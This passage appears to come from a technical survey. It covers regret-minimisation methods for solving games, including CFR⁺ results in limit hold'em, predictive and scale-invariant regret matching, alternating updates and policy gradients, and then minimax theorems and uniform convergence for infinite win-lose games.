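The final strategy's exploitability, meaning its average loss to a perfect counter-strategy, was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. This puts the game's value for the dealer between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths. Someone who played that counter-strategy for 12 hours a day over 70 years couldn't reliably show that they had an edge.

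The proven bound doesn't explain this result. With three actions per decision point, the general bound for CFR⁺ is larger than the whole range of payoffs until about 2 × 10²⁷ iterations. Zinkevich and colleagues proved a tighter bound for CFR in poker that doesn't depend on how finely the cards are grouped, but it applies to the average strategy. Bowling and colleagues used the last iterate as their solution to limit hold'em. It had lower exploitability than the average but no proven convergence rate.

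CFR⁺ also converges quickly in ordinary payoff tables. Tammelin and colleagues tested it on ten 1,000-by-1,000 tables with normally distributed payoffs:

| Exploitability | CFR | CFR⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 510 iterations | 83 iterations |
| 0.0001 | more than 10,000 | 331 |
| 0.000001 | not reported | 4,836 |

Between the last two rows, the exploitability of CFR⁺ falls by a factor of 100 while the number of iterations grows by a factor of about 15, which is faster than 1/T. Random tables of this size are much easier than the worst case, because playing all actions with equal probability already gives a gap of only about 0.2. But regret matching also does well in games with many moves. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) points to experiments in which regret matching substantially outperforms optimistic methods with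 a 1/T guarantee.

### Why the cancellation argument fails

The cancellation between two optimistic Hedge players relies on a fixed learning rate, which regret matching doesn't have. If two actions both have total regrets of 100, new regrets of 0.01 and −0.01 barely change the strategy. If both totals are 0.01, the same new regrets move all the probability to one action.

The length of the vector of totals (the square root of the sum of their squares) therefore acts like the inverse of a learning rate. This length never shrinks in plain regret matching⁺, but it can in predictive regret matching⁺, the optimistic version, which counts the latest regrets twice when it chooses a strategy. In the example above, the predictive version would play in proportion to 2, 4 and 5 instead of 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5. When a player does better than every fixed action, the totals can fall towards zero and the strategy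 can change sharply from one round to the next, which makes it harder for the opponent to predict payoffs. Farina and colleagues found a three-by-three game in which simultaneous play with this rule appears to converge no faster than $T^{-1/2}$.

Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, prevent the vector from shrinking. Their algorithm, first released in 2025, adds the predicted payoffs to the totals, then subtracts from each total whatever number keeps the length of the positive totals unchanged. In the example, the totals are 2.5 each and the predicted payoffs are −1, 1 and 2, so that number is 1. The new totals are 0.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and their squares still sum to 18.75. The player uses the corresponding strategy and then updates the totals by the prediction error alone. This update is again at right angles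 to the positive totals, so their length cannot shrink.

Let $\tilde x_t$ and $x_t$ be a player's strategies before and after the prediction. As in mirror-prox, both players evaluate the game at their earlier strategies to make the prediction, so each player's error is at most proportional to the other's move from $\tilde x_t$ to $x_t$. If P is the sum of both players' squared moves over all rounds, the regret bounds give

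$$0 \;\le\; R^{\text{row}} + R^{\text{col}} \;\le\; c\,(1+\sqrt{P}) - \beta P ,$$

where c and β are positive constants that depend on the game. For large P, the negative term would outweigh the other, so P has to stay below a constant. Total regret is then bounded, and the gap of the average strategies falls like 1/T.

The algorithm has no learning rate to tune, and multiplying all payoffs by the same number doesn't change its strategies. This scale invariance helps in CFR because counterfactual values can be tiny at decision points that the opponent rarely lets the player reach. With Hedge, different decision points might need very different learning rates.

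The 1/T result for payoff tables covers every finite game, but for games with many moves, Zhang and colleagues assume that some equilibrium gives each player a positive probability of making the moves that lead to each of their decision points. The proof weights local regrets by these probabilities, so it does not bound a local regret whose weight is zero. In poker, an equilibrium player may never make certain bets with certain hands, so this assumption can fail. The constants in the bound also depend on the smallest weight, and no one has shown that they stay reasonable in large games.

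### Taking turns

Zhang and colleagues tested four algorithms on three-card Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, liar's dice, small versions of Goofspiel and Battleship, and the three-by-three game. No algorithm was best in every game. In most versions of the new method, the last iterate appeared to converge at a linear rate, which the theory doesn't explain. A form of optimistic gradient descent that adapts its step size to past prediction errors performed about as well as the new method, which suggests that the step size matters more than the regret-matching formula.

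Updating the players in turn usually helped. *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (2026) gives a direct comparison after 10,000 iterations. This table shows how many times higher the exploitability was than with alternating updates:

| | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker | Liar's dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous updates | 119 | 321 | 8 |
| Delay of 2 | 191 | 656 | 39 |
| Delay of 4 | 423 | 1,690 | 441 |
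| Delay of 8 | 904 | 4,780 | 4,430 |

Simultaneous updates correspond to a delay of 1. With alternating updates, liar's dice reached an exploitability of about 5 × 10⁻⁸.

Alternation complicates the proofs because the players' regrets no longer add up to T times the gap. When the row player moves first, the column player responds with a new strategy, but the column player's regret still counts their old one. Nguyen and colleagues measure a player's regret using the average of their strategies before and after each update, which restores the identity up to a constant. They prove that the average strategies of two alternating methods converge at a 1/T rate in games given as payoff tables. One method is a version of Zhang and colleagues' algorithm that uses the last payoffs as its prediction. The other is predictive regret matching⁺ with half the usual prediction, so the example's totals become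 2.25, 3.25 and 3.75. Half is the only fixed fraction for which their key inequality holds on every sequence of bounded payoffs.

With half predictions and alternating updates, the last iterate also converges to a single equilibrium in every finite payoff table. In one table, the same algorithm with simultaneous updates never gets close to equilibrium. In 15 benchmark games with many moves, the alternating version usually reached a given exploitability in fewer iterations and less time than alternating predictive CFR⁺.

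*IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (Sullins and Kash, 2026) independently proves that Zhang and colleagues' algorithm keeps its 1/T rate without the extra evaluation, whether players update together or in turn. The proof uses the growth of the totals to limit how far each player can move between rounds, and it extends to games with many moves under the same assumption about equilibrium probabilities. But alternating predictive regret matching⁺ with full predictions, the strongest method on most earlier benchmarks, has no general convergence guarantee, even for payoff tables.

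### Large games since 2015

Solving limit hold'em required a cluster to store and update the whole game. Recent work has made each iteration faster. *GPU-CFR* (2026) reports an 80-fold speed-up from running CFR on graphics processors. On one subgame from hold'em's last betting round, the implementation in *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) reached about one-seventh the exploitability of the open-source program PokerRL in the same time. The comparison used two newer variants, discounted CFR and predictive CFR⁺, without grouping hands or pruning the tree.

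Self-play has also produced strong programs for games too large to solve in full. Libratus beat top professionals at no-limit hold'em, where players choose their own bet sizes. Obscuro, which uses alternating predictive CFR⁺, reached superhuman strength in Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board. However, beating strong opponents doesn't show that a program is close to equilibrium. In limit hold'em, Hyperborean 2009 lost less to a near-optimal program than its 2008 predecessor did (18.9 versus 22.5 thousandths of a big blind per hand), but its exploitability was higher (441 versus 267).

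### Policy gradients

CFR's classical guarantee is for average strategies, and the algorithm needs values for every action at each decision point. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the current strategy in the direction that improves payoffs in sampled games. *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (Kalogiannis and Farina, 2025) proves that the last iterate of such a method reaches an approximate equilibrium.

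Games with many moves are difficult because a player's payoff depends on products of their probabilities at successive decision points, so it isn't a concave function of those probabilities. But it is linear in the probabilities of whole move sequences. As long as the player reaches every decision point often enough, each set of probabilities is a smooth function of the other, and every local maximum of the payoff is a global maximum.

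To ensure this, each player starts a game with a small probability γ of picking one of their decision points at random and playing towards it. Every action also keeps a minimum probability, and a bonus rewards mixed strategies. The players update in turn, with one learning faster than the other so that it stays close to a best response. For accuracy ε, the number of iterations and the number of sampled games per iteration are polynomial in 1/ε, 1/γ, the inverse of the minimum probability, the number of actions and $2^D$, where D is the depth of the tree. The factor $2^D$ is manageable if the tree branches at nearly every move, because its depth is then about the logarithm of its size, but it can be enormous in a long, thin tree. The main theorems don't specify the powers in the polynomial, so their iteration count can't be compared with CFR's. In tests on four small games, exploitability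 fell steadily and compared well with CFR.

### When a neural network approximates the updates

In the largest games, even one number per decision point is too much to store, so a neural network has to estimate regrets or strategies. The regret identity and CFR's decomposition still apply, because they hold for any strategies. The $T^{-1/2}$ rate holds only until the network's errors dominate.

The squared-totals argument shows how much these errors can matter. Suppose the network's estimates of the average regrets at a decision point are off by at most e, measured as the length of the error vector. After t rounds, the estimated totals are off by at most et, so the new regrets are no longer exactly at right angles to the true totals. This can add up to $2et \cdot L\sqrt{k}$ to the sum of squares in the next round. Over T rounds, the bound becomes

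$$\frac{R(I)}{T} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{kL^2}{T} + e\,L\sqrt{k}} .$$

With three actions, a payoff range of 1 and an error of 0.0001, the bound never falls below about 0.013, however long the players train. The bound on total regret is the sum of these amounts over all decision points. If the network also has to represent the average strategy, errors in that strategy can increase the gap further.

The 1/T guarantees are more fragile because they require prediction errors to shrink as the players' strategies stabilize, and a neural network's errors may not. The policy-gradient theorem assumes a separate set of parameters for each decision point. In a neural network, changing one weight can affect the strategy at many decision points, so the proof's translation between parameters and move sequences no longer holds in general. Kalogiannis and Farina have a result for softmax policies, which turn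 a separate score for each action into probabilities, and they describe it as a step towards guarantees for neural networks.

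## When does an infinite game have a value to approach?

Von Neumann's theorem guarantees a value when both players have finitely many actions. If both have infinitely many, the highest payoff the row player can guarantee may be less than the lowest payoff the column player can hold them to. In that case, no learning scheme can make the duality gap approach zero.

### The larger number game

In the larger number game, each player names a positive integer and the larger number wins. Let a win pay the row player 1 and a loss 0, with ties going to the row player:

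| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | … |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |

Suppose the row player commits to a mixture first. Its probabilities add up to 1, so for any ε > 0 there is a number N that the row player exceeds with probability less than ε. A column player who names N + 1 then loses with probability less than ε, so no mixture guarantees the row player anything above 0. If the column player commits first, the same argument lets the row player win with probability above 1 − ε. In symbols,

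$$\sup_x \inf_y \, x^\top A y = 0, \qquad \inf_y \sup_x \, x^\top A y = 1 .$$

The supremum and infimum replace the maximum and minimum because an infinite set of payoffs may have no largest or smallest member.

Every pair of mixed strategies therefore has a duality gap of 1. By the regret identity, the players' regrets add up to T after T rounds, whatever rules they use.

The average payoff can still converge. Suppose both players use fictitious play and always pick the smallest best response. The row player names 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on, while the column player names 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and so on. The row player wins every other round, so the average payoff tends to 1/2. But ten times the smallest best response is also a best response, and a row player who named it instead would win every round.

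Limiting the numbers doesn't help either. If neither player may go above N, the row player can name N and always win, so the value is 1. If the limit applies only to the row player, the column player can name N + 1 and always win, so the value is 0. These values stay the same however large N is.

### What compactness supplies

Von Neumann's theorem also covered some infinite games. As Holzman recounts, each player can choose from a closed, bounded, convex set in a finite-dimensional space. The payoff must be continuous, concave in the maximising player's choice and convex in the minimising player's.

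Sion relaxed these conditions in *On general minimax theorems* (1958). The convex sets can lie in infinite-dimensional spaces, and only one of them has to be compact, which roughly means that every sequence of choices has a subsequence that converges to a choice in the set. The payoff only has to be quasi-concave for the maximising player, meaning that for any target, the choices that earn at least that much form a convex set. For the minimising player, the choices that keep the payoff at or below any target must form a convex set. The payoff can jump, as long as a player's result at the limit of a sequence of choices is no worse than the results approached along the sequence.

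For a game with mixed strategies, it is enough that both sets of actions are compact and the payoff is continuous. For example, suppose each player picks a number between 0 and 1, and the row player earns the distance between them. Rounding a number to the nearest hundredth changes the payoff by at most 0.005. The game on the 101 rounded numbers is finite, so it has a value. In the original game, the row player can guarantee that value minus 0.005, and the column player can hold them to that value plus 0.005. Finer grids close the remaining distance. (The value is 1/2: the column player picks 1/2, and the row player picks 0 or 1 with equal probability.)

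No finite grid works for the larger number game, because for any two numbers, some choice by the opponent makes their results differ by the full payoff of 1.

Holzman's proofs show how compactness helps the row player find one strategy that works against every column. Suppose the game restricted to the first n columns has a value $v_n$. As n grows, $v_n$ can only fall, and it approaches some limit $v$, so the column player can hold the row player's payoff as close to $v$ as they like. The row player has an optimal strategy for each n. If these strategies converge to a strategy in the row player's set and the payoff is continuous, the limiting strategy guarantees $v$ against all columns.

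In the larger number game, $v_n$ is always 1, because the row player can name n. These strategies have no limit as n grows. If the row player could also name ∞, which beats every integer, the limit would exist and the value would be 1. If only the column player could name ∞, the value would be 0.

Continuity is needed too. Suppose both players can also name ∞, but ∞ loses to every integer. Both action sets are now compact, with ∞ as the limit of the integers, but the payoff jumps at that limit and the game still has no value.

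### Values that players can only approach

A game can have a value even if a player has no strategy that secures it. *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (Hanneke, Livni and Moran, 2021) gives the example of "Guess My Number", in which the row player wins by naming the same integer as the column player. A column player who picks uniformly from 1 to N loses with probability at most 1/N, so the value is 0. But every mixed strategy gives some integer a positive probability, and the row player can name that integer, so the column player can get arbitrarily close to 0 but can't reach it.

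Best responses may not exist either. If the row player names n with probability $2^{-n}$, the column player wants to name the least likely integer, but there is always a less likely one. Assos, Attias and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle*, therefore only require a best-response oracle to return a reply within a small error of optimal.

This doesn't prevent self-play from approximating the value, because an ε-equilibrium still exists for every ε > 0. In Guess My Number, the column player needs to mix only 100 integers for a gap of 0.01. Holzman describes a win-lose game in which the row player has infinitely many actions and the only exactly optimal strategy uses all of them, some with irrational probabilities, but finite mixtures with rational probabilities come arbitrarily close.

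### Measuring a table of wins and losses

Many infinite games have no natural notion of distance between actions, so compactness and continuity are hard to apply. If every payoff is 0 or 1, we can instead use the patterns of 0s and 1s in the payoff table. Learning theory provides three measures of these patterns, treating each row as a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every column.

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of columns on which the rows show every possible pattern. This table has VC dimension 2:

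| | Column a | Column b |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 1 |

The larger number game has VC dimension 1. A number that beats 5 also beats 3, so no row has a 0 against 3 and a 1 against 5. A small VC dimension therefore does not guarantee a value.

The threshold dimension is the size of the largest triangle in the table, after reordering rows and columns if necessary. A triangle has 1s on and below the diagonal and 0s above it. This one has size 3:

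| | Column a | Column b | Column c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on someone who is trying to predict the entries of an unknown row. The adversary picks a column, hears the prediction and declares it wrong, as long as some row still fits all the answers. The next column can depend on the answers so far. In the larger number game, the adversary can force two mistakes using only the numbers 1 to 4 as rows:

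| Row | Answer for column 3 | Next column | Answer for that column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

This is a binary search, so $2^d$ rows of a triangle are enough to force $d$ mistakes. Conversely, a table with Littlestone dimension $d$ contains a triangle of size at least $\lfloor \log_2 d \rfloor$. The threshold and Littlestone dimensions are therefore either both finite or both infinite. The VC dimension is never larger than either of them.

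### Triangles are the only obstacle

Hanneke and colleagues prove that a win-lose game has a value if its triangles have bounded size, or equivalently if its Littlestone dimension is finite. No compactness or continuity is necessary. Their full theorem needs even less. If the VC dimension is finite, a game and all its subgames have values exactly when the table contains no infinite triangle, which would be a copy of the larger number game. (A subgame keeps only some of each player's actions.)

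Holzman removed the condition on the VC dimension, showing that a win-lose game and all its subgames have values exactly when no subgame is a copy of the larger number game.

Two variations show how these conditions differ. In "same-block larger number", each player picks a block k and an integer from 1 to k. The row player wins if both players pick the same block and the row player's integer is at least as large as the column player's. In "same-block subset", the row player picks a block k and a subset of the integers from 1 to k. The column player picks a block and one integer in it. The row player wins if both players pick the same block and the subset contains the column player's integer.

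| Game | VC dimension | Threshold dimension | Littlestone dimension | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger number | 1 | Infinite | Infinite | None |
| Guess My Number | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Same-block larger number | 1 | Infinite | Infinite | 0 |
| Same-block subset | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | 0 |

Both block games contain triangles of every finite size, but neither contains an infinite one because each column has only finitely many 1s. Both games have value 0 because the column player can choose at random among many blocks. The theorem of Hanneke and colleagues guarantees that every subgame of same-block larger number also has a value, but we need Holzman's theorem to show this for same-block subset.

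In an infinite triangle, every row has infinitely many 0s and every column has infinitely many 1s. So if each row of a table has only finitely many 0s, or each column has only finitely many 1s, the table contains no infinite triangle and every subgame has a value.

In the larger number game, the share of 1s tends to 0 along any row and to 1 down any column. A finite table can't have a lower share of 1s in every row than in every column, because the average share over the rows equals the average over the columns, since both count the same entries. Holzman proves that an infinite table contains a copy of the larger number game whenever, for some α < β, the long-run share of 1s is at most α in every row and at least β in every column.

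### How a missing value produces a triangle

Suppose the row player can guarantee at most $u$, the column player can hold them to no less than $w$, and $u < w$. Hanneke and colleagues have the players take turns adding mixtures of finitely many actions:

1. The row player finds a mixture that earns at least $w$ against every column used so far. One exists because, against finitely many columns, the rows have only finitely many distinct patterns. The finite minimax theorem therefore applies, and the column player can't get below $w$ with fewer columns than before.
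2. The column player finds a mixture that holds every row used so far to at most $u$.

Each player now does well by choosing a later mixture than the opponent, as in the larger number game. The rest of the proof finds single actions with the same property.

If the VC dimension is finite, an equal mix of at most N actions can replace each mixture with an error of at most $(w-u)/3$ in any payoff, where N is the same in every round. For any two rounds, we can then form two tables with at most N rows and N columns. One pairs the row player's later actions with the column player's earlier ones, and the other pairs the row player's earlier actions with the column player's later ones. The entries are all 0 or 1, so only finitely many pairs of tables are possible.

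By Ramsey's theorem, there is an infinite sequence of rounds in which any two rounds give the same pair of tables. The table with the row player's later actions has a higher value than the other, so at some position it has a 1 where the other has a 0. We take the row actions at that position from every other round of the sequence, and the column actions at that position from the rounds in between. The row player then wins exactly when their action comes from a later round than the column player's, so these actions form an infinite triangle.

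Without a bound on the VC dimension, N could grow from round to round, and there might be infinitely many possible tables. Holzman instead adds limits of existing rows to the game, which makes the set of rows compact. The row player then has a strategy that guarantees the earlier limit $v$, but that strategy may use rows that weren't in the original game.

Each added row is the limit of a sequence of original rows, so any column it beats also loses to all but finitely many rows in the sequence. If the game has no copy of the larger number game, then for any ε > 0, some finite mixture of those rows beats each of these columns with probability at least 1 − ε. The row player can therefore replace the added row with this mixture and reduce the probability of winning by at most ε. In the larger number game, the added row is ∞, and no mixture of integers can replace it.

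### Payoffs between 0 and 1

When payoffs can take any value between 0 and 1, the size of the differences matters. If the winner of the larger number game changed the payoff only from 0.50 to 0.51, the two sides of the minimax equation would differ by just 0.01. The "fat" versions of the three dimensions therefore count only patterns with a margin of at least ε:

- The fat-shattering dimension replaces the VC dimension. Each column has a cutoff θ, and a payoff counts as high if it is at least θ + ε and low if it is at most θ. The rows must show every pattern of high and low.
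- The sequential fat-shattering dimension replaces the Littlestone dimension. The adversary's cutoff can change with the earlier answers as well as with the column.
- The fat-threshold dimension replaces the threshold dimension and uses one cutoff for the whole triangle.

Suppose the larger number still wins, but the row player gets 1/2 + 1/(2m) for a win and 1/2 − 1/(2m) for a loss, where m is the smaller of the two numbers. The table still has an infinite triangle of wins and losses, but the gap between a win and a loss is 1/m, which shrinks as m grows. With a margin of 0.1, no triangle can have more than 21 rows. The game has a value of 1/2, which each player can approach by naming a very large number.

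Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010) showed that a learner can keep regret growing more slowly than T when the sequential fat-shattering dimension is finite at every margin. The regret proof of the minimax theorem then shows that the game has a value. Daskalakis and Golowich (2021), in *Fast Rates for Nonparametric Online Learning*, prove the same minimax theorem by adapting the triangle argument, again without assuming compactness or continuity. The theorem holds even if each player may mix only finitely many actions.

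They also show that if a game's fat-shattering dimension is finite at every margin, the game and all its subgames have values exactly when the payoff table contains no infinite triangle. In such a triangle, the payoffs on one side of the diagonal are all close to one number and those on the other side are all close to a different number. If the numbers differ by α and every payoff is within β of its number, the two sides of the minimax equation differ by at least α − 2β in that subgame.

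Holzman, citing a personal communication from 2023, reports that Hanneke has extended the result to all games with bounded payoffs, with no condition on the fat-shattering dimension. In this version, the forbidden pattern is an infinite triangle in which every payoff on one side exceeds every payoff on the other by at least a fixed amount.

All these exact conditions cover a game together with its subgames. For a single game, no exact condition is known, and Holzman doesn't expect one that depends only on the patterns in the table. A forbidden pattern in one part of the table may not prevent the game from having a value if a player has better actions elsewhere, as when the column player can name ∞.

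## Where is uniform convergence over a class of strategies needed?

Self-play in a finite game with known payoffs needs no statistical assumptions. The regret identity is exact, and Hedge's regret bound depends on the number of actions only through its logarithm. With infinitely many actions, that logarithm is infinite and the bound is useless. Bounds for this case often rely instead on uniform convergence, which means that one sample gives accurate payoff estimates for every strategy in a class. Data that an opponent can influence require a stronger form of uniform convergence than independent samples do.

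### Accuracy for every function at once

Let $F$ be a class of functions on some set, and draw k independent points $z_1,\dots,z_k$ from a distribution $P$ on that set. The class has uniform convergence if, for every ε and δ above 0, some sample size k works for every $P$ and gives

$$\sup_{f\in F}\;\Big|\frac1k\sum_{s=1}^k f(z_s)-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,f(z)\Big|\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The ordinary law of large numbers covers one function chosen in advance. Here the same sample has to be accurate for all of them, including any function that someone picks after looking at the sample.

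If the functions take only the values 0 and 1, uniform convergence holds exactly when the VC dimension d is finite. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, give the sample size as

$$k = C\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where C is a constant. A sample of that order is also necessary.

### Replacing a mixed strategy with a few actions

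In a finite game, about log n/ε² random draws from an optimal mixture can replace the mixture itself. The same argument works for infinite win-lose games, with the VC dimension in place of log n. Each column defines a function that maps every row to the row player's payoff against that column. Suppose the row player's mixture secures $v$. If the average of each of these functions over k rows sampled from the mixture is within ε of its mean under the mixture, then playing the sampled rows equally often secures $v$ − ε.

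The relevant dimension is that of the opponent's actions. For the row player's mixture, d is the size of the largest set of rows on which the columns show every pattern of wins and losses. *Uniformly Supported Approximate Equilibria in Families of Games* (Levy, 2022) confirms in a footnote that using the opponent's dimension is intentional. The two players' dimensions can differ a lot, but either both are finite or neither is, because if the rows have VC dimension V as functions of the columns, the columns have a dimension below $2^{V+1}$ as functions of the rows.

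The argument that a finite dimension is enough compares the first k draws with k more from the same mixture. Suppose the first set is off by more than ε for some column. If k is at least 2/ε², the second set is within ε/2 of the truth for that column with probability at least 1/2, and then the two sets differ by more than ε/2 there. So the probability that the first set is off by more than ε for some column is at most twice the probability that the two sets differ by more than ε/2 for some column.

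Now pair up the draws and toss a coin for each pair to decide which draw goes into which set. For one fixed pattern of wins and losses on the 2k rows, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of such a difference to $2e^{-k\varepsilon^2/8}$. There may be infinitely many columns, but by the Sauer–Shelah lemma they show at most $(2ek/d)^d$ different patterns on 2k rows. Adding up over the patterns gives

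$$\Pr\big(\text{some column is off by more than } \varepsilon\big)\;\le\;4\Big(\frac{2ek}{d}\Big)^{d} e^{-k\varepsilon^2/8}.$$

The right-hand side falls below 1 once k is of order (d/ε²) log(1/ε), and some set of k draws then works against every column. Talagrand removed the logarithm with a finer argument that groups similar functions at several scales.

For example, the row player hides at a point on a circle, and the column player searches an arc covering a quarter of it. The row player can escape with probability 3/4 by hiding uniformly at random. Arcs of this length can pick out every subset of two nearby points but not every subset of any three points, so d is 2. With ε = 0.1, the bound falls below 1 at about 18,500 draws, so some mixture of about that many hiding places lets the row player escape any given arc with probability at least 0.65.

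Three equally spaced hiding places are enough. No quarter-circle covers more than one of them, so the row player escapes with probability at least 2/3. The bound is much larger because it holds for every mixture in every game of dimension 2, and because it relies on random draws where a careful choice would do better.

If d is infinite, the columns can show all $2^{2k}$ patterns on some sets of 2k rows, and that number grows faster than the exponential factor shrinks. The conclusion can then fail. Suppose the row player names a number between 0 and 1, and the column player names a finite set of numbers and wins if it contains the row player's number. A row player who draws uniformly from [0, 1] wins with probability 1 against every finite set, but one who mixes only k numbers always loses to the set of those k numbers. In self-play where each player picks a single action per round, the row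 player's average strategy after T rounds uses at most T numbers, so some finite set always beats it, however large T is.

For payoffs between 0 and 1, Levy uses the pseudo-dimension, which gives each of the opponent's choices its own cutoff between high and low payoffs. It is finite for games whose payoffs satisfy a fixed number of polynomial equations and inequalities. If each action is a single number and the payoff is one polynomial of degree 3, Levy's formula gives a dimension of at most 28, whatever the coefficients, so the same limit on the number of actions works for the whole family of games. Levy also shows that if the payoffs depend on an extra number λ through such polynomial equations and inequalities and stay bounded, the value of the game approaches a limit as λ goes to 0.

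Continuity alone doesn't provide such a limit. Levy takes finite payoff tables in which players need about log n/ε² actions and interpolates the payoffs between the entries. Each resulting game is continuous on the unit square, so for every ε its players have near-optimal strategies that use finitely many actions. But no single number of actions is enough for all these games.

### When the opponent reacts

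The sampling argument assumes that the distribution is fixed before anyone samples from it. But in self-play, the column player's next action can depend on everything the row player has done, including any sampling.

Suppose both players name numbers between 0 and 1 and the larger number wins. To save memory, the row player keeps a random half of the column player's past numbers. The column player finds out which ones and moves up after a number that the row player keeps, and down after one that the row player drops:

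| Round | Column player's number | Does the row player keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.75 | No |
| 3 | 0.625 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.6875 | No |

Every number the row player keeps is smaller than every number the row player drops, so naming 0.65 beats the whole record but only half of the full history. More rounds don't help, because the column player can continue the binary search indefinitely. These payoffs are threshold functions, which have VC dimension 1, so an independent sample of a few hundred numbers would have been accurate to within about 0.1.

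Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, measure how far a class is open to this kind of manipulation. Imagine a binary tree with a column at every node. Fair coin tosses $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_T$, each worth 1 or −1, decide whether to go right or left, so the column in round t, written $z_t(\sigma)$, depends on the earlier tosses. The sequential Rademacher complexity is

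$$\mathfrak{R}_T \;=\; \sup_{\text{trees}}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sup_i\, \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \sigma_t\, A\big(i,z_t(\sigma)\big)\Big].$$

A large $\mathfrak{R}_T$ means that, for most sequences of tosses, some row has payoffs that happen to match the coins. When a process generates the columns one at a time, a row's expected payoff in a round is its average given everything before that round. The row's error is its expected payoff minus its actual payoff, averaged over T rounds. The largest error over all rows is at most $2\mathfrak{R}_T$ in expectation, even if the process reacts to past play. This largest error vanishes for all such processes exactly when $\mathfrak{R}_T$ goes to zero.

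For threshold functions, a binary-search tree ensures that, for every sequence of signs, some row wins on every 1 and loses on every −1, so $\mathfrak{R}_T$ is 1/2 for every T. For n rows with payoffs between −1 and 1, $\mathfrak{R}_T$ is at most $\sqrt{2\ln n/T}$, which is also Hedge's bound on regret per round. In that sense, Hedge's bound already included the ln n term that a sequential uniform convergence theorem gives for n rows.

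Alon and colleagues proved that, for win-lose payoffs, the sequential version of uniform convergence holds exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. If that dimension is d, a random sample of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ represents the opponent's whole history to within ε for every row, however long the history is and even if the opponent watches the sampling. To keep the sample accurate after every round, not only at the end, a player can replace old entries at random during play, which adds only a term of order log log T to the numerator.

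### Low regret over an infinite class

The Littlestone dimension d gives a regret bound because it limits how many different sequences of entries the rows can have over T rounds. Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm predicts the entries of an unknown row and makes at most d mistakes. For any sequence of T columns, we can therefore recover a row's entries from a list of the rounds in which the algorithm mispredicts them. Each possible list defines a forecaster, which follows the algorithm except in the listed rounds, where it predicts the opposite.

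A list has at most d rounds, so for T ≥ d there are at most $(eT/d)^d$ forecasters, and one of them matches the best row. Running Hedge on the forecasters gives regret of order

$$\sqrt{T\ln\big((eT/d)^d\big)} \;=\; \sqrt{d\,T\ln(eT/d)} .$$

Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz gave this argument in 2009 and proved a lower bound of order $\sqrt{dT}$. Alon and colleagues removed the logarithm in 2021.

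These results are about prediction. In a game, a player can only play their own actions, and a forecaster's rule may not correspond to any mixture of rows. Hanneke and colleagues therefore replace each forecaster with mixtures of actual rows that nearly agree with it in all but a few rounds. They find these mixtures with their minimax theorem and keep them small with the sampling argument for independent draws. The resulting player has regret of order $\sqrt{dT\log(T/d)}$, a guarantee that relies on both versions of uniform convergence.

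The standard optimal algorithm isn't practical because it has to compute the Littlestone dimension of one subclass after another, which Assos and colleagues point out is hard even when everything is finite. For payoffs between 0 and 1, *Majorizing Measures, Sequential Complexities, and Online Learning* (2021) tightened the regret bounds based on the sequential fat-shattering dimension.

### A value needs neither version

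The larger number game has VC dimension 1, so any mixed strategy can be replaced by a few independent draws from it, played with equal probability, with little change in payoff against any opposing strategy. But the game still has no value, so uniform convergence for independent samples doesn't guarantee that good strategies exist.

Holzman gives a game that, like same-block subset, has a value despite an infinite VC dimension. The row player names a finite set of positive integers whose size is at most its smallest member, such as {3, 8, 20}. The column player names one integer and loses if it is in the set. For any k, the row player's sets can pick out every subset of the integers from k to 2k − 1, so the VC dimension is infinite. The value is 0.

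Mixing equally over a range of large numbers doesn't achieve this. A column player who picks uniformly from 101 to 200 always loses to the set of all 100 numbers. Instead, the column player should name each integer i up to N with probability proportional to 1/i. If the smallest member of the row player's set is a, the set has at most a members, and each contributes at most 1/a. The row player therefore wins with probability at most

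$$\frac{1}{1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1N},$$

which goes to 0 as N grows. It drops below 0.1 at N = 12,367.

A game can have a value without finite Littlestone dimension, so a proof that the value exists doesn't imply that a no-regret algorithm can find it.

### Games known only from data

In many applications, each payoff is an average over random circumstances, such as the cards in a deal or the customers in a market, and the players have only a sample of them. Let $\hat A$ be the payoff table averaged over the sample. If every entry is within α of its true value, every pair of strategies satisfies

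$$\mathrm{gap}_A(x,y)\;\le\;\mathrm{gap}_{\hat A}(x,y)+2\alpha ,$$

because the payoff of each player's best reply changes by at most α. An ε-equilibrium of the sampled game is therefore an (ε + 2α)-equilibrium of the true one.

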